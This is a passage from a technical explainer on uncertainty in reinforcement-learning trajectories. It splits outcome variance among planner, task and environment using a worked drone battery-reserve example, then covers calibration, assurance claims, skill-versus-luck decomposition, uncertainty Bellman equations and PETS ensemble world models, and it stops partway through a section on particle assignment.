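# Uncertainty in Reinforcement-Learning Trajectories: Separating Planner, Task and Environment, and Judging Whether a Controller Can Be Trusted with a Mission

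## Trajectories, uncertainty and assurance: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn numerical rewards. Engineers use it to build controllers for drones, robots and vehicles. The same controller can succeed on one run and fail on the next because the wind or its orders have changed. Two controllers trained in the same way can also behave differently, because training is partly random. Engineers therefore run a controller many times, mostly in simulation, and measure how much the results vary. This variation matters when someone has to decide whether to give the controller a particular mission, and the right response depends on the cause. Gusts require a larger battery margin, a controller that has never encountered strong wind needs more training, and an unclear order needs to be clarified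 with whoever gave it.

The subject grew out of research on trust in automation. Around 2015 and 2016 several groups tried to make machines report their own confidence in a task. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes the early attempts as ad hoc. For example, a scheme that Hutchins and colleagues published in 2015 needed experts to assign a confidence value beforehand to every scenario the machine could meet. In 2016 Aitken and colleagues proposed "machine self-confidence", built from five factors, which they aimed to compute from what a planning algorithm already produces. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2017) surveys the wider field of methods that help users understand how to trust autonomous systems. On 31 January 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced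 Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to human teammates. The announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (DARPA, 2019), includes an example from the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, in which a rider must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car tells people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has made fewer than 100 attempts. With so few attempts, 99% means about one mistake, and a second would lower the figure to 98%. The programme's web page, DARPA's *CAML*, now lists it as complete.

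### A drone and its battery

In a hypothetical example, a drone flies out to survey some land and comes back. A dispatcher sends it on a short route or a long one. Its control software comes from one of two training runs, A and B, which used the same algorithm and settings and differed only in their random numbers. The wind varies. The outcome of interest is the battery reserve at landing, in percentage points of full charge.

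The state describes the situation at one moment, including the drone's position and speed, its remaining charge and the wind. An action is what the drone does next, such as changing its heading or throttle. The environment then produces a new state. Much of the literature models this as a Markov decision process. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) that in such a process, the chance of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the state description includes as well as on how the world behaves. If the drone has no wind sensor, the wind becomes a hidden variable, and the current readings leave out something that affects the next state.

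A policy is the rule that picks the action: in this state do that, or do that with probability 0.7. Planner is the wider word for whatever chooses the actions, whether a trained policy or a search algorithm that works out a route on the spot. After each step the drone receives a reward, a number set by its designers, perhaps +1 for each photograph and a small penalty for each unit of charge. The return (nothing to do with the flight home) is the sum of the rewards over the flight, often with later rewards discounted:

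return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps into the flight counts for 37% of its undiscounted value. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from take-off to landing (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on). *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes rewards optional in its formal definition, since the states and actions already determine them. A rollout is one trajectory produced by running the planner in a simulator or a world model. A world model is learned from data and predicts the next states from the current state and the actions. For example, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained neural networks that take a starting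 state and a whole sequence of actions and give a probability distribution over all the states up to a chosen horizon. Each sample from that distribution is one predicted flight.

### Where the uncertainty comes from, and what kind it is

Planner uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome that comes from the planner's training, approximations or random sampling. Runs A and B ended with different policies, so the reserve at landing depends partly on which policy is aboard. Search algorithms also introduce planner uncertainty. Israelsen and colleagues point out that working through every combination of state and action is often impractical, so robots commonly use approximate planners, some of which improve the longer they run.

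Task uncertainty is uncertainty about the goal, the starting conditions or the success criterion. For the drone, it is uncertainty about the route. Not every change in the job changes the task in this sense. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a delivery truck that must cross a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that steals its doughnuts. The task changes if the truck must also save fuel, but not if it carries bread instead of doughnuts, because it can deliver either about equally well.

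Environment uncertainty concerns how the world responds to actions. Gusts belong here, and so do hidden variables and sensors that misread.

Uncertainty from any of the three sources can reflect chance or ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty is what the modeller treats as chance, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. For reinforcement-learning agents, Acharya and colleagues class noise and unobserved variables as sources of aleatoric uncertainty, and scarce data, data unlike the training data, and modelling errors as sources of epistemic uncertainty.

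The definition says "treats as" because what counts as chance depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people would call pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states the general rule that noise in one model can become structure in a model that tracks more variables. If the drone had a sensor that detected gusts before they arrived, the planner could predict part of what was previously chance.

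Crossing the sources with the kinds gives six cells.

| Source | Aleatoric (chance) | Epistemic (ignorance) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The policy picks between two headings at random, with fixed probabilities | Nobody has found out how the policy from run A copes with strong wind |
| Task | Each day's orders are a random mix of short and long routes, in known proportions | The order reads "survey the farm" and leaves open whether the far field counts |
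| Environment | Gusts vary from minute to minute | Nobody has measured the usual wind behind the ridge |

Training runs don't fit neatly into this grid. Before a policy is installed, whether it will be A or B is like a coin toss. Once A is installed, which policy is flying is no longer random, and the uncertainty left from training is ignorance about how good A is. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* uses a similar grid of sources and kinds, with statistical and systematic sources. It deliberately leaves the statistical-aleatoric cell empty, because statistical uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows and aleatoric uncertainty does not.

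Some uncertainty also doesn't fit the usual pairing of "aleatoric" with "irreducible" and "epistemic" with "reducible". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this with an example in which a hidden fact has two equally likely values and completely determines the outcome. Data from normal use never reveal the fact, so the uncertainty stays at one bit however much of that data is collected, but a single observation of another kind removes it. A battery gauge could behave this way. Suppose the gauge always reads five points high or always reads five points low, and the flight logs record only its readings. The uncertainty about which error it has is epistemic, but more flight logs would not reduce it, whereas a short bench test would remove it.

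Researchers also disagree on how to measure ignorance. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the definitions, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each of which assigns all its probability to a different answer. The learner's ignorance is as high as it can be if measured by the disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if measured by the size of the set of remaining models.

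The division into planner, task and environment is a way of ordering the literature. No standard prescribes it, and studies divide uncertainty differently. Acharya and colleagues use only aleatoric and epistemic. Israelsen and colleagues separate the agent (its algorithms, models and data) from its context, which includes the hardware as well as the surroundings. A processor that overheats and cuts a search short is part of the context in their scheme but a source of planner uncertainty in the three-way one. In work on language-model agents, *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) maps aleatoric uncertainty to the environment and epistemic uncertainty to the limits of the agent's reasoning, which leaves no obvious place for a policy that acts at random or for the unmeasured wind behind the ridge. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) has separate terms for the task specification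 and the user's first request, and adds the uncertainty of each later turn. Two studies can therefore both report "epistemic uncertainty" and have measured different things, so it helps to ask what varied from run to run in each.

### From rollouts to probabilities

Suppose the drone's operator wants at least 20 points of reserve at landing. Engineers can rarely calculate the chance of that from equations, so they use Monte Carlo estimation. They run the planner N times, each time with freshly drawn conditions, and use the share of runs that meet the standard as the estimate, p. If 900 of 1,000 runs land with 20 points or more, p is 0.9. Its standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling, is √(p(1 − p)/N), here just under one percentage point. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

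That formula accounts only for sampling error. If all 1,000 rollouts used policy A, they carry no information about policy B. If the simulator leaves out a ridge in the real terrain, even a million rollouts will only give a precise estimate for terrain without the ridge. Rollouts can also miss rare failures. If one flight in 10,000 ends in a crash, a batch of 1,000 rollouts will contain no crash about nine times in ten. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard tests of reinforcement-learning agents detect rare catastrophes so inefficiently that they can create a false sense of safety. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, review methods that instead search for the disturbances that make a system fail.

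A single flight cannot show whether a 90% forecast of success was right, since a drone whose battery runs flat after such a forecast may simply have been unlucky. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the missions given a 90% chance of success, about nine in ten should succeed. Meteorologists were the first to check forecasts this way. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened, and it rained on half the occasions when the forecast put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

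Brier also supplied the score that the field still uses. The Brier score is (f − o)², averaged over all forecasts, where f is the forecast probability of success and o is the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and ran from 0 to 2.) A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, because the error is 0.5 every time.

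Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that squaring the difference between f and o rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest exactly when f = p. If the score were the absolute difference instead, forecasters would do best by rounding every forecast to 0 or 1.

A score below 0.25 does not by itself show that forecasts are useful. If the drone succeeds on nine missions in ten, someone who forecasts 90% every morning, whatever the weather, scores 0.09 and is perfectly calibrated, but gives a dispatcher no help in deciding which mornings to keep the drone at home. Brier wrote that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies is not enough, because the most useful forecasts are the ones near 0 and 1, and one has to know how often the forecaster makes them.

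### What assurance asks for

Assurance requires evidence that a system meets a stated standard in a stated use. The international vocabulary for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. It specifies limits on the property's value, limits on the uncertainty about whether the value stays within them, and the period and conditions in which the claim applies. For the drone, a claim might be that policy A, flying the long route this season in winds of up to 8 metres per second, lands with at least 20 points of reserve on at least 95% of flights.

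An average return cannot support such a claim, because it can hide bad flights. A controller that always lands with about 30 points and one that lands with 33 on nine flights and 3 on the tenth have the same mean, but only the steady one meets the standard. The return is also in the wrong units, because it adds up whatever the designers chose to reward. In the doughnut example, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 for running into the gang, figures that Israelsen and colleagues call arbitrary. Ten extra steps therefore lower the return as much as a robbery. Discounting is especially awkward for batteries, which fail late in a flight. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash 300 steps into the flight shrinks to about 5% of its original size. Finally, the average holds only for the mixture of routes and winds that the simulator drew.

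*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with a simulated delivery vehicle that starts with 250 units of energy. One requirement, which has the right form, is that the vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal with energy to spare. It did so in 60.2% of 1,000 trials, passing by 0.2 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so a second batch could easily have failed. The successful runs had a comfortable 161 units left on average, but that average excludes the four runs in ten that did not count as successes.

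Another requirement allows the vehicle no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The development team in the example relied on an average of 15.94 steps per mission, but many individual missions could still have exceeded the limit. The verification team then ran 250 trials with the vehicle starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle. The arrival rate was 57.6%, too small a drop to mean much over 250 trials, but the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues judged that the vehicle met neither requirement from those starting points, and advised returning to the training and test plans.

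## Theory: splitting the variation in outcomes among planner, task and environment

The simulated delivery vehicle did worse when its testers started it near obstacles, a weakness that the average over all starting points had hidden. The law of total variance shows how much of the spread in a set of results comes from a condition of that kind. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. For an outcome X and a condition Y that varies from run to run,

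Var(X) = Var(E[X | Y]) + E[Var(X | Y)]

where E is an average and the upright bar means "given". Var(E[X | Y]) is the variance between the means of the different conditions. E[Var(X | Y)] is the variance that remains within each condition, averaged over the conditions. The law needs only a finite variance, so the results do not have to follow a bell curve.

Applying the law again to the remaining variance splits it further. If G is the drone's battery reserve at landing, taking out the task and then the planner gives

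Var(G) = Var(E[G | task]) + E[Var(E[G | task, planner] | task)] + E[Var(G | task, planner)]

The terms, from left to right, are the task's, the planner's and the environment's.

### The drone's reserve, worked through

Suppose the drone lands with these mean reserves, in percentage points of full charge:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Mean for the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 30 | 26 | 28 |
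| Long route | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Mean for the policy | 23 | 17 | 20 |

All four pairs of route and policy are equally likely, and in each the wind adds a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 points).

The two route means, 28 and 12, each lie 8 points from the overall mean of 20, so the task contributes 8² = 64 to the variance. On the short route, the policies lie 2 points either side of the route's mean, which gives a variance of 4. On the long route, they lie 4 points either side, which gives a variance of 16. The planner contributes the average of these two variances, which is 10. The wind contributes another 16, so the total variance is 90.

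Taking the planner out first gives slightly different figures. The policy means, 23 and 17, each lie 3 points from 20, so the planner contributes 9. Changing the route moves policy A by 7 points either side of its mean and policy B by 9. These variances, 49 and 81, average 65, which is the task's contribution. The total is still 90, but 1 unit has moved from the planner to the task.

That unit is an interaction. Policy B loses 18 points from the short route to the long one, and policy A loses only 14, so the loss depends on the pairing of policy and route. No calculation can assign the interaction to one of them alone, so listing it separately is clearer: task 64, planner 9, interaction 1, wind 16. The interaction can also be much larger. If A beat B by 4 points on the short route and lost to it by 4 on the long one, the policies would have equal means, and every difference between them would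 be interaction.

The shares depend on the dispatcher's schedule as well as on the drone. The task accounts for 71% of the variance when half the flights are long. If only one flight in ten is long, the total variance falls to about 44 and the task's share to 52%. If every flight is long, the task contributes nothing, the total is 32, and half of it comes from the planner. A dispatcher deciding on a particular long flight needs this last calculation, because the route is already known.

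A small share of the variance can still decide whether a policy is acceptable. On the short route, the planner contributes only 4 of the 20 units of variance. But if the wind's effect follows a bell curve and a policy must keep at least 20 points of reserve on at least 95% of flights, policy A passes with 99.4% and policy B fails with 93.3%. On the long route, the planner's share of the variance is larger, but neither policy is fit for the mission, since A keeps that reserve on about 16% of flights and B on about 0.1%.

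### Estimating the shares from real runs

Engineers have to estimate the true means in such a table. A common shortcut, varying one factor at a time from a baseline and adding up the variances, gives wrong answers. Starting from policy B on the long route, the variance is 16 from changing the policy, 81 from changing the route and 16 from the wind. The sum is 113, or 126% of the true total. Starting from policy A on the short route, the sum is 69, or 77% of the true total.

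*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports this problem in a study where a language model writes the reward function and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains on it. In several environments, the one-at-a-time variances added up to more than 100%. A second design crossed five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws) for the language model with five for the training, giving 25 combinations. This removed the double counting, but with only one run per combination, the leftover term still mixed the interaction with all other random variation. In the drone example, the interaction's 1 and the wind's 16 would be combined into a single term of 17.

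Repeating each combination separates them. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world within 32 steps. There were 30 training seeds for each of two kinds of network. Each final policy played 64 test maps, and Reveron-Fonseca then replayed it three more times on every map with new random draws. The statistical model was

result = overall mean + seed effect + map effect + seed × map interaction + noise

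The simpler network, which has no memory, succeeded on about 59% of test episodes. Based on the published variance components, its training seed accounts for about 1% of the variance between single episodes, the map for 37%, their interaction for 8% and noise for 54%.

These categories do not correspond one-to-one to planner, task and environment. A map fixes both the starting positions, which belong to the task, and the walls, which belong to the environment. The noise comes from the policy's random choice of actions on the same map, so it is planner uncertainty, although it could easily be mistaken for environment uncertainty. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a similar warning about language-model agents trained with tools that fail at random. In that experiment, between 87 and 88% of the measured variance arose within tasks, but this figure combines the policy's randomness, the schedule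 of tool failures and their interaction, so it is not the environment's share.

### A training procedure and a deployed policy

The planner's 16 units on the long route describe the training procedure, and someone about to train a policy can use them to judge how far the result could fall from the average. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates variation across training runs from variation across rollouts of one fixed policy. For both, it reports the width of the middle half of the results and the mean of the worst results, because variance treats unusually good results the same as dangerously bad ones. The algorithms with the best median performance in its tests were not always the most reliable.

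The distinction determines where extra testing helps. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) gives the variance of an average score over R training runs, each evaluated on S episodes:

variance of the average = (algorithm variance) / R + (sample variance) / (R × S)

Algorithm variance is the variance between training runs, and sample variance is the variance between episodes of the same policy. For the drone on the long route, both equal 16 if every new training run is equally likely to produce a policy like A or one like B. With ten training runs and ten flights each, the variance of the average over all flights is 1.6 + 0.16 = 1.76. Flying each policy 100 times instead of ten lowers this only to about 1.62, while doubling the number of training runs and keeping ten flights each lowers it to 0.88.

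Reveron-Fonseca's measurements show the same pattern. Detecting a 5-point difference in final success between the two kinds of network takes 43 pairs of training runs with one evaluation each, and still takes 36 with three. But the remedy depends on the measure. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in the yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had "acquired" the task, and replaying the saved policies changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs, so repeated evaluation made that verdict much more reliable. For claims about new maps, the sample of 64 maps by itself leaves an error of about 7 points either way for the simpler network, however many policies the engineers train.

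What counts as planner variation also depends on what the experimenters allow to change. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) treat the algorithm's settings as part of the algorithm and draw them at random, in roughly 27,000 training runs across fourteen tasks. Their planner variation therefore includes the choice of settings, whereas a team that has already fixed its settings would want the variation from seeds alone. Kleuker and colleagues also rescale the returns separately for each task. This is a reasonable way to compare unlike tasks, but it changes how much of the variance the task accounts for.

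The training seed can affect mainly one part of a task. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes physical robot-arm tests of policies that learn by copying demonstrations rather than from rewards. Four versions of the SmolVLA policy, each trained on 200 demonstrations with a different seed, failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes. When the arm did start, they succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 episodes. The study found no significant difference between these success rates, though with so few episodes it could have missed a real one. Still, an engineer would first investigate why the arm fails to start. For another policy, ACT, the differences between the four seeds were no larger than chance could explain.

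Once engineers install policy A, the variance on the long route falls from 32 to 16, and the remaining planner uncertainty is about how A behaves. After 25 test flights on the long route, the standard error of A's observed mean reserve is √(16/25) = 0.8 points. Further flights reduce this uncertainty only for conditions like those flown.

An average over training runs can therefore mislead an assessor. On the short route, policies A and B together meet the 20-point limit on about 96% of flights, which would satisfy a 95% standard, but a drone using policy B fails that standard. An assessor would make the reverse mistake by applying A's test record to a retrained version, which could turn out like B.

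### Skill and luck within one flight

The variance figures describe many flights. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) divides the return from a single flight into the part due to the agent's actions and the part due to the environment's response. In its introductory example, two people choose lottery numbers and one wins a million dollars. In a fair lottery, both choices have the same expected reward, so the difference in their winnings is due to luck.

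The division uses two standard quantities. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Then

skill(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

luck(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

where s′ is the next state. Skill is how much better the chosen action is than the policy's own average in that state. Luck is how much better the next state is than the average next state after that action. Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment as an imaginary second agent, "nature", that picks the next state according to the transition probabilities, so luck is simply nature's version of skill. Adding up the steps gives the whole return exactly:

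G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [skill(sₜ, aₜ) + γ luck(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

The sum works because skill and discounted luck at one step add up to rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Over a whole trajectory, each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only the rewards and the starting value.

Suppose the drone's only reward is its reserve at landing, with no discounting. On the long route, the expected reserve under policy A is 16 points at take-off. It is still 16 when the drone reaches a ridge, where the policy picks one of two headings at random with equal probability. Flying over the ridge has an expected reserve of 18 points and flying round it 14. On this flight the policy picks the way over, so skill adds 2. An unusually strong headwind then lowers the reserve by 5 points more than expected, and the drone lands with 16 + 2 − 5 = 13.

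"Skill" here is relative to the policy's own average. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state scores zero for skill on every flight, however bad it is, because its action in each state is also its average action there. Comparing two policies requires scoring the actions of one against the values of the other. The luck terms average to zero, so the expected sum of these skill terms equals the difference in expected return between the two policies from the same start. Scored against policy A's values, policy B's actions on the long route total −8 on average, which is B's expected return of 8 minus A's 16.

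The equation is exact when the values and transition probabilities are known, but in practice both are estimates. Pan and Schölkopf train a neural network to compress the possible transitions into a small set of codes, which makes the average next value feasible to compute. Any error in the network shifts credit between skill and luck.

### Policy variance and environmental variance, step by step

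The squares of the skill and luck terms lead back to variances. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives a recursion for the variance of the return that remains from step t onwards. Write vₜ for that variance, averaged over the states the policy reaches at step t. Then

vₜ = E[cₜ] + γ²vₜ₊₁

cₜ = E[Var(rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ)] + Var(Q(sₜ, aₜ) | sₜ)

Here E[Var(rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ)] is the environmental variance at step t, which comes from uncertainty about which state will follow a given action. Var(Q(sₜ, aₜ) | sₜ) is the policy variance, which comes from the policy choosing randomly among actions of different value. Li derives the recursion by applying the law of total variance twice, conditioning first on the action and then on the next state. If the environment is deterministic, the environmental variance is zero and all the variance comes from the policy's choices. This is the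 case in text generation, Li's main interest, because adding a chosen word to a text has only one possible result.

The recursion corrects a simplification in the drone example, which labelled as "wind" all 16 units of variation that remain once the route and the policy are fixed. That label is right only if the policy never acts at random. At the ridge, the policy chooses at random between headings with expected reserves of 18 and 14, so policy variance accounts for 4 of the 16 units and the wind for the other 12. The engineers could remove those 4 units by making the policy always take the better heading.

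If both headings led to an expected 16 points, the policy would be just as random but the policy variance would be zero. Li makes the same point with an easily computed measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices, 1 minus the sum of the squared action probabilities. When returns lie between 0 and 1, policy variance cannot exceed this number. A low value therefore rules out an important choice at that state, but a high value does not establish one, because the policy may be choosing among equivalent actions.

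To measure the two variances separately, engineers must restart many rollouts from the same state and action. If the rollouts share only the state, the spread in their outcomes mixes variation from the policy's choice with variation from the environment's response. A simulator can usually restore the state, but engineers flying a drone outdoors cannot reproduce the same gust. Li does not settle how many such rollouts are needed to separate the variances reliably.

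In Li's recursion, "policy variance" measures the variation caused by a given policy's random choices during a flight. The planner variance in the table of routes and policies measures the difference between policies from separate training runs. A policy that never acts at random has zero policy variance, but it may still be an unlucky result of a training procedure whose results vary widely.

### When the transition probabilities are unknown

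Skill, luck and Li's recursion all take the transition probabilities as given. Often nobody knows them, as with the unmeasured wind behind the ridge. Bayesian methods represent this ignorance as a probability distribution over possible models of the world, which narrows as data arrive. The law of total variance applies again, with the model as the condition:

Var(G) = Var(E[G | model]) + E[Var(G | model)]

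Suppose the usual wind behind the ridge is equally likely to be mild or strong, and policy A's mean reserve on the long route is 19 points in mild wind and 13 in strong wind. The epistemic variance, Var(E[G | model]), is 9. If gusts still add a variance of 16 in both cases, the total variance is 25. Measuring the usual wind would remove the epistemic variance, reducing the total to 16.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. They estimate the epistemic part, whereas distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole spread of returns, mainly concerns the aleatoric part. They count both the policy's random actions and the environment's noise as aleatoric, so their aleatoric part combines two sources that Li's recursion separates.

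Ignorance about the world can concern what will happen or what it is worth. EUBRL, an algorithm that Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, propose for exploring unknown environments, computes a separate epistemic term for each. One option for the transition term is mutual information:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If one model gives a gust a probability of 1 and another gives it a probability of 0, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of zero, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. If both models give a probability of 0.5, the average and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit. The epistemic uncertainty is then zero, and the uncertainty about the gust is attributed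 to chance. The reward term is computed the same way, with rewards in place of next states.

In the drone's case, the transition term belongs to the environment. The reward term belongs to the task if the rewards represent what the customer wants and the program has to learn them. Neither term covers ignorance about the planner. EUBRL merges the two terms into a single number, η(√x + √y), where x is the transition term, y is the reward term and η is a scaling factor. This number is enough for exploration, where the program only has to identify actions it would learn from. Someone assessing a mission should look at x and y separately, because a wind survey reduces x and a conversation with the customer reduces y.

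These terms cover one step, and a mission has many. An uncertainty Bellman equation adds them up along the trajectory in the way that the ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards. The version that O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, introduced is

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + E[u(s′, a′)]

Here u is the long-run uncertainty about the value of action a in state s. The local uncertainty, ν, is the variance of the estimated mean reward plus a term for the variance of the estimated transition probabilities. The average over next states and actions uses the policy and the mean of the possible models. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is at least as large as the true epistemic variance of the value.

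The equation adds variances rather than standard deviations, and the gap between the two totals grows with the length of the mission. Suppose a flight has ten legs, and the estimate of mean battery use on each leg has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors in these estimates are independent, the variances add up to 10, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 points for the whole flight. Adding the standard deviations would give 10 points, about three times too much. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a similar chain to explain why methods that add a separate bonus at each step explore long paths too much. Replacing random exploration with their equation improved a standard game-playing program on 51 of 57 Atari games. This shows that the estimate guides exploration well, but it doesn't show that the estimate is the right size.

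Luis and colleagues turn the bound into an equality. Their local uncertainty is the total variance of the next state's value under the average model, minus the aleatoric part, which is the variance of that value within each possible model, averaged over the models. In a small worked example, the exact epistemic variance at the starting state is 15.7, while an earlier bound gives 21.3, about 36% too high. The local uncertainty can be negative, as it is at that starting state.

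The equality depends on two assumptions. The first is that no state recurs within an episode, which a designer can ensure by including the time step in the state. The second is that the uncertainties about different state-action pairs are independent, which is hard to accept for the drone. If one unmeasured wind affects all ten legs, the errors rise and fall together, and the true standard deviation is 10 points, while the uncertainty Bellman equation gives only 3.2. For neural networks, Luis and colleagues replace the exact local term with the disagreement among an ensemble of value estimates, which in theory gives an upper bound rather than an equality.

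The epistemic figure also depends on the program's starting beliefs. Ma and Lee prove that a confidently wrong starting belief can, with high probability, make EUBRL choose an inferior action indefinitely, because the computed uncertainty is too low for it to try the alternative. For a drone, a low epistemic variance may mean that engineers have measured the wind well, or only that they assumed they knew it.

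### Entropy along a trajectory

Variance needs a numerical outcome. Language-model agents often produce text and calls to software tools, and for them some researchers measure the entropy of the trajectory itself. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out the chain rule:

H(a₁…a_T, o₁…o_T | s₀) = Σ [H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

Here oₜ is what the agent observes after action aₜ, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of actions and observations before aₜ. H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) is the uncertainty about the agent's next action, and H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ) is the uncertainty about how the tools or the environment will respond. The rule separates the planner's uncertainty from the environment's at every step, much as Li's recursion does for variance.

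Lin and colleagues point out that H(a₁…a_T | s₀) cannot be written as Σ H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁), because the histories hₜ₋₁ contain observations that the first expression omits. Suppose the drone always flies straight ahead first, then meets a gust from the left or the right with equal probability, and always steers against it. Given the history, each action is certain, so the sum is zero. But someone who knows only the starting state cannot tell which way the drone will steer, so the action sequence has 1 bit of entropy, which comes from the wind. A valid rule for actions alone would condition each action on the starting state and the earlier actions, without the observations.

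Even the correct total does not give the chance of success. Lin and colleagues note that a policy may spread its choices over equally valid actions, and that a low-entropy step can be confidently wrong. If the drone picks at random among eight equally safe headings, its choice has an entropy of 3 bits, but the randomness does no harm. If it always takes the one heading that runs into the ridge, the entropy is zero and every flight fails.

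## Simulation experiments: forecasting whole trajectories with learned models

Separating the sources of uncertainty in a flight requires a model of how the world responds to actions. If nobody has written one, engineers can train a world model on recorded flights and use it to simulate flights with the planner in control.

Errors in such a model compound, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. If the model misplaces the drone by 0.1 metres and the dynamics enlarge any deviation by 5% per step, the error grows to about 13 metres over the next 100 steps. By then the predicted flight may have reached conditions that the recorded flights never covered, where the model is even less accurate.

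### How an ensemble forecasts a flight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling", to control simulated robots with little data. A lot of later work builds on PETS.

The training data consist of N recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. PETS draws N of them at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Five such draws give five slightly different data sets, and PETS trains one network on each. Every network takes a state and an action and returns a bell curve for the next state, with mean μ and variance σ². For a single state variable, the training loss for each transition is

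loss = (μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ²

where s′ is the next state in the recording. The first term penalises errors, but less heavily if the network gives a large variance. The second term penalises large variances. A network therefore does best when its variance matches the typical size of its squared errors, which with plenty of data is the aleatoric variance. Epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement among the five means. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's variance can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data, so a small σ² is no reassurance in unfamiliar conditions.

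To forecast a plan's outcome, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. It assigns each particle to a network, draws the next state from that network's bell curve, and repeats this with the next planned action until the plan ends. The plan's score is the average return over the 20 simulated trajectories. PETS scores many plans, concentrates its search around the best ones, and executes only the first action of the best plan it finds. Then it plans again from the state the robot has reached.

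On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as one leading model-free algorithm and 1/125 as much as another. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best in all the test tasks except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. Single networks without variances did worst. The method of carrying uncertainty from step to step made only a minor difference, but PETS replans at every step, so errors late in a plan do little harm. The method matters more for a forecast made before take-off, which can't be corrected along the way.

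### One network for the whole flight, or a new one at each step

Chua and colleagues tried two ways of assigning particles to networks in PETS. A particle either keeps one network for the whole trajectory or gets a newly drawn one at every step.

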